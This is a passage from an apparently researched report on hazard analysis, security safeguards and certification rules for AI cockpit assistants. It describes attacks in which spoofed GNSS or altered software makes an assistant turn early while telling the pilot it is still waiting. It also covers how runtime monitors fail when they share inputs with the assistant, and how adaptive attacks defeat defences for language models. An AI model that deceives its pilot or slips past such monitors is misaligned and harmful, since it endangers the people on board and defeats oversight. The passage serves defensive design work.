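- H2: the aircraft flies into severe weather
- H3: the aircraft has too little fuel to reach a suitable airport.

The next table describes the control structure.

| Controller | Command | Feedback | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
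| Air traffic control | Clears the new route | The pilot's reply, radar or position reports | Where both aircraft are and when they will turn |
| Pilot | Approves or rejects the route, or enters one by hand | Displays, weather radar, radio | What the controller has cleared, and from which point |
| Assistant | Enters the approved route in the FMS | The clearance, the aircraft's position, the current route | Whether the pilot has approved the route and the aircraft has passed NORDA |
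| FMS | Guides the autopilot along the route | Position and speed | Which route is active |

The table shows two problems. The pilot and the assistant can both enter a route, so each might wait for the other to do it. The controller also learns of a wrong turn only from the next radar return or position report. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 150 km between position reports sent ten minutes apart.

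The command to analyse is "enter a new route in the FMS".

| Type | Unsafe version | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not enter the approved route, and the old one leads into the storms | H2 |
| Wrongly given | The assistant enters a route with a wrong waypoint, and the detour uses more fuel than the aircraft can spare | H3 |
| Too early | The assistant enters the route before the aircraft has passed NORDA, while the other aircraft is crossing | H1 |
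| Too late | The assistant enters the route when the aircraft is already in the storms | H2 |
| Out of order | The assistant enters a route before the controller has cleared it, and it crosses another aircraft's path | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | The assistant transfers four of the seven waypoints, and the aircraft flies on from the fourth towards high ground | H1 |

"Applied too long" doesn't fit, because entering a route is a single command. It would fit if the assistant kept revising the route after the pilot had told it to stop.

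The third row, in which the assistant enters the route too early, could have at least four causes.

A faulty connection drops the words "after NORDA" from the clearance. The rest still looks like a valid instruction to turn, so the assistant enters the route immediately. The constraint is that the assistant must not enter a route from an incomplete message. Engineers can test this by deleting each part of the message in turn and checking that no route reaches the FMS.

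**A false sensor input.** An attacker's GNSS signals place the aircraft 15 km ahead of its true position. The assistant therefore enters the route

15,000 ÷ 250 = 60 seconds

too early. As a constraint, the assistant must wait until a position source that GNSS has not corrected also shows the aircraft past NORDA. Testers can move the simulated GNSS position forward, first suddenly and then slowly, and measure how early the aircraft turns.

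This constraint can contribute to another hazard. After hours over an ocean, an inertial-only position might be 10 km behind the true one, so the aircraft would turn 40 seconds late, which would take it towards the storms. Analysts therefore have to check each new constraint against the other rows of the table.

An attacker who has altered the assistant's software can make it enter the route early and tell the pilot that it is still waiting for NORDA. The attacker can also remove any rule inside the assistant, so the constraint has to apply to another part of the system. For example, the FMS must treat every route from the assistant as a draft until the pilot presses a button wired directly to the FMS. Security testers can check this by taking full control of the assistant's software and trying to activate a route without the button.

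**A wrong belief held by the pilot.** The new button gives the pilot a way to cause the same hazard. The pilot sees that a clearance has arrived, assumes that it applies at once and presses the button before NORDA. Nothing has broken and nobody has attacked the aircraft. One constraint is that the FMS must show "not before NORDA" beside the button, and that fewer than 5% of lone pilots may press it too early in simulator trials. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that 60 pilots would all get it right is

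0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%,

so a trial of 60 pilots without a mistake would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. The FMS could also block the button until the aircraft passes NORDA, but false position data might then unlock it too soon.

### Analyses of new cockpits and aircraft

The published analysis closest to a cockpit assistant concerns voice commands. *Safety in Single-Pilot Operations* (Carvalho, 2026), a March presentation from Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, examined a concept in which pilots could use voice commands as an alternative to levers when setting the landing gear, flaps and other equipment for landing. Carvalho listed five losses and four hazards, then analysed one unsafe control action in detail: giving a voice command when the cockpit is too noisy for the recognition system to work.

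Carvalho gave three possible reasons for this. The system might not indicate that it is unavailable, the pilot might believe that it is available, or the pilot might know that it isn't and keep trying anyway. The third would add to the pilot's workload and leave the aircraft unprepared for landing. Four requirements follow:

- the system must tell the crew when noise has made it unavailable
- training must teach pilots to recognise this condition
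- training must teach them not to persist
- procedures must set out what to do instead, such as using the levers or abandoning the landing.

Only the first of these changes the machine, while the other three rely on a pilot who may be busy and have no colleague to move the levers. The analysis covers crews of one or two, so it does not measure how much a second pilot would help. Carvalho also considered speech patterns, speed limits, badly timed commands and conflicting voices in the cockpit. The work on conflicting voices could naturally be extended to include an attacker, for instance one whose voice comes over the radio loudspeaker. A small group with experience in human factors, commercial flying and flight-deck operations checked the results, but nobody has yet tested them in a cockpit.

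Elizebeth and colleagues carried out a much larger analysis of electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs), which are meant to carry a few passengers over short distances. They studied flights between London Heliport and Silverstone with one pilot on board. They worked with the UK aviation regulator, air traffic services, operators, manufacturers and helicopter pilots, and drew separate control structures for five phases, from regulatory preparation to landing.

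| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 317 |
| High-priority unsafe control actions | 110 |
| Causes found for those 110 | 377 |
| Requirements to address the causes | 432 |
| Distinct high-priority requirements | 124 |
| High-priority requirements that existing rules, policies and procedures did not cover | 56 |

In one case, a controller clears an eVTOL onto a route or height that conflicts with nearby traffic. This could happen because another aircraft has left its planned route without the controller or the eVTOL's crew knowing. The analysts proposed an automatic alert when an aircraft's position, height or speed is not as expected. They also found that jamming or a corrupted signal could change a correct clearance before it reached the pilot. The same analysis can thus cover faults, misunderstandings and interference.

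Of the 56 gaps, 27 also apply to today's helicopter flights. Several concern organisations rather than aircraft. For example, the analysts wanted regular reviews of the regulator's team that issues NOTAMs, a requirement that a fault tree of the aircraft would probably not include. A gap is a requirement that no existing rule covers, and flights may be safe without it. The analysts also treated the aircraft as a black box with no autonomous functions, so the counts are weak evidence about an onboard assistant. They left the causes of the other 207 unsafe control actions for later work.

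Accident records offer a check on such lists. A 2025 study used records of 47 accidents and 237 incidents involving small single-pilot jets, interviews with specialists and a survey of 100 airline pilots. It found that the human-factors hazards came mainly from having no second crew member to help monitor, manage workload, maintain awareness of the situation and check decisions. This supports the way STPA represents the problem, because removing the second pilot from an STPA diagram removes a source of feedback to the first.

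Both the small-jet pilots and the airline pilots preferred a highly automated cockpit to a second pilot on the ground. Such a cockpit would leave more commands to software, and the records contain little evidence about how an AI assistant would handle them. STPA is more useful here because analysts can apply it before the system exists.

### Comparisons with older methods

The broadest review of STPA in aviation is the FAA-sponsored evaluation by Thomas and Van Houdt. About 20 FAA specialists, along with experts from NASA, ICAO, EASA and Brazil's aviation authority, applied STPA to real systems that had gone through the standard safety process and later shown problems in service. The participants did not know about these problems, yet they found flaws that the original teams had missed. This is better evidence than their opinion about the 737 MAX, whose flaws they already knew. All the participants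 thought STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about people and automation.

The evaluation's findings come from surveys and small exercises, not a full certification project, and they are not the agencies' official positions. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so he has a stake in the method.

One case that Thomas and Van Houdt describe is harder to dismiss, because STPA identified a type of failure before it occurred. Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that engineers had already designed, assessed by the standard methods and flown for two years. The analysis revealed a potentially catastrophic common-cause failure and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Regulators approved other systems with the same functions without using STPA. On two later occasions, such systems unexpectedly shut down both engines in the way the analysis had predicted. However,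 this is one success, chosen by supporters of the method.

Another comparison concerned a drone that detects and avoids other aircraft. Separate expert teams analysed it with STPA and with a functional hazard assessment. The hazard assessment missed five of nine types of unsafe coordination completely, and these accounted for about 45% of the known dangerous scenarios. It also missed 55% of the scenarios in the other four types. If both figures refer to the same list, the hazard assessment missed

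0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 75%.

But the benchmark relied heavily on scenarios that STPA had identified, so the comparison shows what the hazard assessment missed much better than it shows what STPA missed.

Elizebeth and colleagues cite a study of a car's collision-avoidance system that compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the parts and ask how each could fail. STPA found more software errors, while the older method found more component failures. An aircraft with an assistant can have both kinds of problem, so it makes sense to use both methods. Other studies they cite found that STPA identified everything the older methods did and more, so researchers disagree about whether it could replace them.

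Thomas and Van Houdt report that regulators have accepted STPA in at least one security case, in which the manufacturer Embraer applied it to an FMS and proposed it as an alternative to ED-202A, the predecessor of today's European security process. But the FAA still had no guidance on how applicants should submit an analysis based on STPA, or how its own staff should judge one. The participants also pointed out that manufacturers have little reason to show regulators dangers that the standard methods would not have revealed.

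### Priorities without probabilities

STPA can show that an assistant might enter a route too early, but not whether this would happen once a year or once in a billion flight hours. Some participants in the FAA-sponsored evaluation saw this as an advantage. They argued that a probability for human error is misleading because it ignores the circumstances, and that new technology has no history from which to calculate one. Those are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but designers still have to decide which problems to fix first.

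The number of results makes this decision difficult. In the route example, one command has six unsafe versions. With four causes for each and one constraint per cause, there would be

6 × 4 = 24

constraints. An aircraft with 50 such commands would have 1,200. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, report that analyses of complex systems can produce a few thousand. In the eVTOL project, removing duplicates cut the 432 requirements to 202.

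The project team also developed a way to rank the unsafe control actions, which El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*. Part of the ranking is

severity × controller's influence.

Severity runs from 1 to 20. Influence runs from 1 for the aircraft's commander to 6 for the regulator, because a regulator's decision can affect many flights. Multiplying the two can produce strange rankings. A commander who asks too late to land at a busy aerodrome in poor visibility could cause a fatal accident, and this error scores 20 × 1 = 20. A regulator who approves a scheduled flight too late mainly disrupts business, but this error scores 4 × 6 = 24.

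The other part of the ranking comes from experts' scores, which put the commander's late request well ahead. El Badaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the influence factor may misjudge particular commands, and suggest scoring each command separately. Separate scores would be essential for a cockpit assistant, because the pilot and assistant are near the bottom of the hierarchy but can do immediate harm.

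The experts also disagreed with each other; two of them ranked the same pair of unsafe control actions in opposite orders. To reduce the effect of such differences, the team varied every score randomly by up to 10% in 1,000 simulations and used the average ranking. This shows whether small changes in the scores would alter the order, but experts can disagree by more than 10%. Most scores were whole numbers from 1 to 3, so a score of 2 would vary only between 1.8 and 2.2, while another expert might have given a 3. The simulations also cannot correct a mistaken assumption that all the experts share.

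Chen and colleagues rank the requirements with a second formula:

score = 0.4 × type + 0.3 × novelty + 0.15 × time + 0.15 × cost.

A requirement scores higher if it removes the cause completely, if existing rules don't cover it, and if it is quick and cheap to implement. The team combines this score with the priority of the unsafe control action, so a cheap fix for a trivial problem should not come first. Training and procedures get the lowest score for type, and warnings get the second lowest. All four of Carvalho's requirements for voice commands would fall into these two groups, which suggests looking for a design that works in a noisy cockpit.

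The novelty factor is less convincing. It rests on the assumption that a problem is unlikely to occur if existing rules cover the requirement. Airline procedures already require pilots to check a new route before activating it, but a tired pilot flying alone may not do so carefully. The team has tried the formula only on the eVTOL project and does not claim it will work everywhere.

Ranking cannot restore what the analysts left out. If the diagram for the route example omitted the supplier of the waypoint database, no unsafe control action would involve that supplier. Thomas and Van Houdt therefore recommend a team with varied expertise, led by someone with years of experience in large STPA projects. Such people are scarce, and even a large project may lack enough reviewers. In the eVTOL work, one person sometimes reviewed the results on behalf of a whole organisation. Elizebeth and colleagues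 found that a standard list of possible causes saved effort and made different analysts' results more alike.

Software can do some of the searching for possible attacks. *Don't panic!*, a conference paper on attacks against flight management systems, presents Cassandra, a method that automatically identifies attacks that could affect safety. It combines STPA-Sec with formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a model of a system. A computer can work through far more combinations than a person, but it can search only the aircraft design and threats that people have described to it.

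## Design safeguards and certification rules

The most useful safeguards are outside the assistant, so an attacker who alters it cannot remove them. They work whether a wrong output comes from a fault, a false signal or altered software. Consultants working for EASA made a similar point about aircraft design, that rules written for safety can also protect against attacks. On board, an accidental failure and an attack may differ only in intent.

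### Limiting what the assistant can reach

A one-way link from the avionics to the assistant, often called a data diode, keeps an altered assistant from sending commands to the flight management system. The avionics end can only transmit and the assistant's end can only receive, so software cannot reverse the flow.

One drawback is that the assistant cannot request that a lost message be resent, so the avionics have to send everything several times. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, independently of the others, sending three copies reduces the chance of losing the message to one in a billion. The pilot also has to type in any route the assistant recommends, which brings back the typing errors that automatic loading prevents.

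A data diode enforces a one-way link, but attackers could bypass it if there is another way in, such as an open maintenance port behind the diode. In February 2026, the FAA published a directive that requires locks on network interfaces on some Bombardier aircraft to keep out unauthorised users (National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026)).

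If the assistant has a path to the controls, designers can limit its authority, but the limit has to apply to the total effect as well as to each action. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the number of movements. Boeing's revised version acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Without a limit on the total, an assistant allowed to add up to one minute to a flight without approval could add 20 minutes in 20 steps.

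Limiting the assistant's authority prevents false data or altered software from directly causing a large manoeuvre. But it also limits what the assistant can do if the pilot collapses. Designers could give the assistant more authority in that case, but an attacker might then try to make a healthy pilot appear unconscious. The limit also fails if the pilot approves every recommendation without checking it.

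### Cross-checks and runtime monitors

An independent cross-check answers the same question using different data and software. For example, a separate program could calculate the stopping distance from another supplier's runway data. This would catch false data from one source or an error in the assistant's model. It requires an extra database or sensor, and a rule for what happens when the two answers disagree.

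Programs written separately do not always fail independently, because different teams can find the same part of a problem difficult. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave the same specification to programmers who worked separately and produced 27 versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

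A runtime monitor tests each action the assistant proposes against fixed limits, such as height above terrain and fuel on arrival. If the proposal fails, the monitor blocks it or hands over to a simple fallback, such as the conventional autopilot on the existing route. The monitor's task is easier than a second assistant's because it only has to recognise an unsafe proposal, not find the best diversion airport. Engineers can test the monitor and fallback much more thoroughly than a large learned model.

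This arrangement gives little protection if the monitor uses the same inputs as the assistant. In the example of the route that must not start before waypoint NORDA, a monitor using the same spoofed GNSS position would also place the aircraft past NORDA and approve the early turn.

The effect is large even if the monitor's logic is excellent. Suppose that false inputs cause one dangerous proposal in 10,000 hours, and errors inside the assistant cause another. The monitor catches 99% of dangerous proposals when its own data are correct. With independent data, the rate of dangerous actions is

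0.01 × (0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.000002 per hour.

With shared data, the monitor misses every case caused by a false input:

0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000101 per hour.

That is about 50 times as many. Perfect logic would barely improve the second figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the inputs. The monitor therefore needs its own connection to suitable sensors, and preferably its own processor and power supply. This adds weight, wiring and certification work.

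A monitor also has to act while the fallback can still prevent an accident. If an aircraft descends at speed *v*, the monitor takes time *t* to react and the fallback then produces an upward acceleration *a*,

height lost = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*).

If an aircraft begins to recover after a two-second delay and then accelerates upward at 2.5 metres per second squared, it loses 40 metres before levelling off from a descent of 10 metres per second, and 240 metres from a descent of 30 metres per second. A monitor with a narrow margin may act too late, but one with a generous margin will interrupt some safe manoeuvres.

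Blocking an action can be dangerous too. *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis* (Sun and Fleming, 2022) divides time into periods when an action must not start, can safely start or must start. Suppose the aircraft in the NORDA example will pass the waypoint in five minutes and has to turn within eight to avoid the storms. The turn must not start in the first five minutes. It can start in the next two, and it must start in the eighth minute if it has not already.

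Now the storms move closer, and the aircraft has to turn within four minutes, which no longer leaves a safe time for the turn. A monitor that enforces only the NORDA rule would keep blocking the turn as the aircraft flew into the storms. It needs another option, such as prompting the pilot to ask the controller for a different heading. Sun and Fleming suggest that their method could help design monitors for AI-based systems, but they did not test one.

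The best evidence from flight comes from the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which in effect monitors the pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and flies a recovery if the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a manoeuvre over Arizona. This shows that a simple fallback can work at the last moment, but a fighter can pull up much harder than an airliner, and a computer could define this particular danger precisely.

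Bad advice is harder to block when it is plausible. Eslami and Yu found that a car's safety check accepted wrong speeds that were within the car's physical limits. The published trials of cockpit assistants do not show how well a monitor would handle an attack that used plausible bad advice.

### Switching the assistant off

An off switch can stop further harm from almost any fault or attack if the pilot notices the problem. The switch should cut the assistant's connection to other systems without relying on the assistant's software, because altered software could ignore a stop command.

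Switching off the assistant does not undo what it has already done. A false route may still be in the flight management system, and a wrong fuel figure may still be on the pilot's notepad. The aircraft should mark every value that came from the assistant so the pilot can find and check it. Flight instruments, radios, basic navigation and the conventional autopilot must also work without the assistant, and pilots need practice flying without it. Keeping these systems is expensive if the manufacturer hoped to replace some of them with the assistant.

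An attacker might want the pilot to switch the assistant off. In the simulator study by Smith and colleagues, false alarms led some pilots to turn off their terrain warnings. Separate switches for separate functions would reduce the loss, since a pilot could stop the assistant from loading routes but keep its fuel calculations. However, they would also give a busy pilot more to understand.

In single-pilot operations, switching off the assistant may remove the only substitute for a second pilot. If a flight cannot safely do without the assistant, it is an essential function, and designers would have to provide another way to do its work, either on board or on the ground.

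### What a mathematical proof can show

Formal verification can make these safeguards more reliable. Engineers write a precise statement about a program, such as "no input can make it write outside its own memory", and a computer checks a proof that the statement is true. Unlike tests, which can cover only some inputs, a proof can cover every input within its stated limits.

Such proofs used to be too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write some machine-checkable proofs, which could make the method practical for more programs. A proof still holds only within its stated limits. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size does not cover larger inputs.

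On an aircraft, similar proofs could cover the software that reads incoming messages, checks signatures on updates or enforces the assistant's permissions. Engineers could prove, for example, that the assistant cannot activate a route unless the pilot has pressed the button. Such proofs would remove many of the flaws that attackers use to take over a system.

Proving that the software running a learned model works correctly does little to show that the model's advice is right. The software could multiply every weight correctly and never crash while the model recommends the wrong airport. To prove the advice right, engineers would need a precise definition of good advice in every situation, which nobody has. They can prove narrower statements about a model, as Cohen and colleagues did for small changes to runway images.

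The definition can also be wrong. If engineers forget that a clearance may apply only after a certain waypoint, they could prove that the assistant follows every clearance immediately. The proof would be valid, but the aircraft would turn too early. Sun and Fleming cite an FAA report's finding that systems can pass formal verification and still be incorrect. They also quote Leveson's argument that verification shows only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

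### The rules in December 2026

Aviation has separate rules for the aircraft, for the organisations that build and operate it, and for software built with machine learning. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FAA proposal of August 2024 | Electronic attacks on airliners, engines and propellers | Apparently not final; the FAA still sets conditions for individual designs |
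| EASA's aircraft security specifications | Electronic attacks on aircraft, including small aeroplanes and helicopters | Adopted in July 2020 |
| Part-IS | Information security in aviation organisations | Fully applicable since 22 February 2026 |
| EASA's AI trustworthiness proposal | Assurance of AI systems and their use by people | Proposed in November 2025; not final |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of aircraft systems that use machine learning | Draft consultation in 2025; publication unconfirmed |

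**The FAA proposal** would turn the conditions it has imposed on individual designs since 2009 into a general rule. According to the FAA, those conditions generally require manufacturers to protect or isolate systems from unauthorised access, prevent harmful changes to them, and establish procedures that maintain the protection in service. The new rule would require manufacturers to identify security risks, assess their severity and likelihood, and reduce them as necessary. They would also have to consider how an attack could spread from one system to another, which matters for an assistant connected to many systems.

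The proposal uses the definition of IUEI that excludes physical attacks and jamming. It is less clear whether GNSS spoofing is excluded, because the FAA lists digital GPS data as a possible source of vulnerability. An assessment limited to the electronic attacks in this definition could overlook the effects of jamming that removes data an assistant needs, although ordinary safety assessments should cover the loss of a signal.

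The Aerospace Industries Association expected a final rule in the second half of 2026, but there is no sign that the FAA has issued it. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), last updated on 15 September, does not list a final rule. On 4 December, the proposal was also absent from the US government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*, which lists rules awaiting White House review. Neither absence is conclusive, because the FAA's list appears incomplete and rules leave the review list when their review ends.

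The delay has had a limited effect on new airliners, because the FAA intends to keep the same basic requirements. In June 2026, the FAA set special conditions to protect the systems of a Honeywell-modified Boeing 757 from unauthorised external access. These conditions are narrower than the proposed rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). A general rule would make the requirements more consistent and save manufacturers and the FAA some work.

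Small aircraft may get less scrutiny, even though many of them already fly with one pilot. The FAA considers its existing general safety rules sufficient for them. EASA has security specifications for small aeroplanes, but it planned to exempt the simplest ones when they fly under visual flight rules, according to the Aerospace Industries Association. The exemption is reasonable for an aircraft with basic instruments, but less so if its owner adds an assistant that can control the flight.

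**Part-IS** is the EU's set of information security rules for aviation organisations. It has applied to design and production organisations since October 2025 and to most others, including airlines, since February 2026. Each organisation must run an information security management system to identify security risks that could affect safety, deal with them and keep checking that its measures work. The rules could help protect an assistant's training data, update servers and maintenance laptops, but complying with them does not certify the assistant.

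An airline can comply with Part-IS and still depend on data that another organisation handles badly. *An Aircraft Cannot Defend Itself Against Cyber Threats Alone* (Pace Bonello, 2026) argues that no rule clearly governs connections between organisations, such as the one between a company that signs a navigation database and the airline that uses it. Pace Bonello, who manages information security at the operator Jetfly Aviation, wants regulators to set matching duties for both sides of each connection. These duties would also help with controllers' messages, which the aircraft can authenticate only if the ground system signs them.

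### Approving software that learns from examples

In conventional certification, developers trace each part of a program to a requirement. A learned model has no line of code for "recognise a runway in rain", so regulators need other evidence.

EASA's approach includes what it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the model has to work, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and measure how well the trained model performs on examples it has not seen. For a runway detector, the conditions would include the weather, the light and the types of runway. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project to find practical ways of meeting these requirements. The approach also covers explainability and how people use the system.

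These requirements address ordinary errors better than attacks, because a data set can represent the weather at European airports but not what future attackers will try.

ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States) would give manufacturers a detailed process to follow. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, is developing it with SAE International, an American standards body. They formed their joint committee in 2019. The draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and it is unclear whether it has since been published.

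A manufacturer that followed ED-324 once it was published could still lack agreed guidance on some attacks. EUROCAE lists a separate draft report on the information security of AI, due at the end of 2026, and another, due in mid-2027, on gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a cockpit tool that warns A320 crews when their approach is likely to become unstable. UK regulators tried it in a simulator and found significant gaps in its readiness for certification, its practical use and its treatment of human factors. Its data came from particular airlines and airports, and it gave a text warning but no advice. Pilots said they usually recognised unstable approaches without it.

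The United States is at a similar stage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA favours gradual progress, starting with lower-risk uses.

### Questions the rules leave open

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes between learned AI, which developers train and then freeze before use, and learning AI, which continues to change in service. EASA's guidance concentrates on models that developers freeze before approval. An assistant that learned from each flight would not fit this approach, because it would soon differ from the version that regulators approved.

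A frozen model can still become less accurate as traffic patterns, procedures and airports change, a problem engineers call drift. The SafeTeam Consortium found that a forecasting tool for air traffic controllers had no way to detect drift. It also found no dedicated approval route for such a tool if the tool only gave advice. If developers retrain a model to correct drift, regulators have to decide how much of the original evidence still applies. Regulators and manufacturers could agree in advance which changes are allowed and which tests each new version has to pass, as US regulators already allow for some medical devices.

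Security fixes raise a related problem, because the fleet stays exposed until regulators approve the change and airlines install it. Suppose that 500 aircraft have a flaw, approval of the fix takes six months and airlines then install it at a steady rate over three months. The total exposure is

500 × (6 + 3 ÷ 2) = 3,750 aircraft-months.

Halving the installation time would reduce exposure by 375 aircraft-months, while halving the approval time would reduce it by 1,500. Switching off the vulnerable function across the fleet within two days would cut total exposure to about 33 aircraft-months, which is another reason to design an assistant that airlines can operate without.

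Faster approval is also risky because a hurried patch could introduce a fault into every aircraft. Airlines could sometimes go back to an earlier approved version, as many did in the A320 recall, but that may restore old security flaws. Pace Bonello suggests designing aircraft so that operators can change cryptographic keys and methods without full recertification. This would help with stolen keys and broken ciphers, but not with a flaw in the AI model.

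The rules also don't settle how hard testers should try to break a learned system. A fixed set of attacks mainly shows whether developers have prepared for those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates near zero. An aircraft assistant that uses a language model could have the same weakness, although the study did not test aviation systems. Regulators could require testers to know the defence, adapt their attacks to it and work for a stated amount of time. They could also ask for new tests when attack methods improve.

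The pilot unions ECA and IFALPA want strict limits while these questions remain open. They argue that AI should meet the same certification standard as any other aircraft system, and they reject "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can trace. Taken literally, rejecting such systems would exclude many neural networks, including some that only detect runways. The unions also demand that investigators be able to reconstruct what the pilot saw. This is easier to achieve, because the aircraft could record the assistant's inputs, software version and displays. They object to regulators' efforts to build "trust" in AI, and say that trust should follow from certification and training.

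Manufacturers have different priorities from the unions. The Aerospace Industries Association wants common standards that several regulators will accept, so that companies don't have to prove the same thing in different ways. Both groups want clear rules, but they disagree about how much authority an AI assistant should have. Honeywell's DARWIN can take over tasks when it detects signs that the pilot is in trouble, whereas the unions want the pilot to choose every option and start every action. A technical standard such as ED-324 can help show whether DARWIN works as intended, but regulators still have to decide whether to allow it that much authority.
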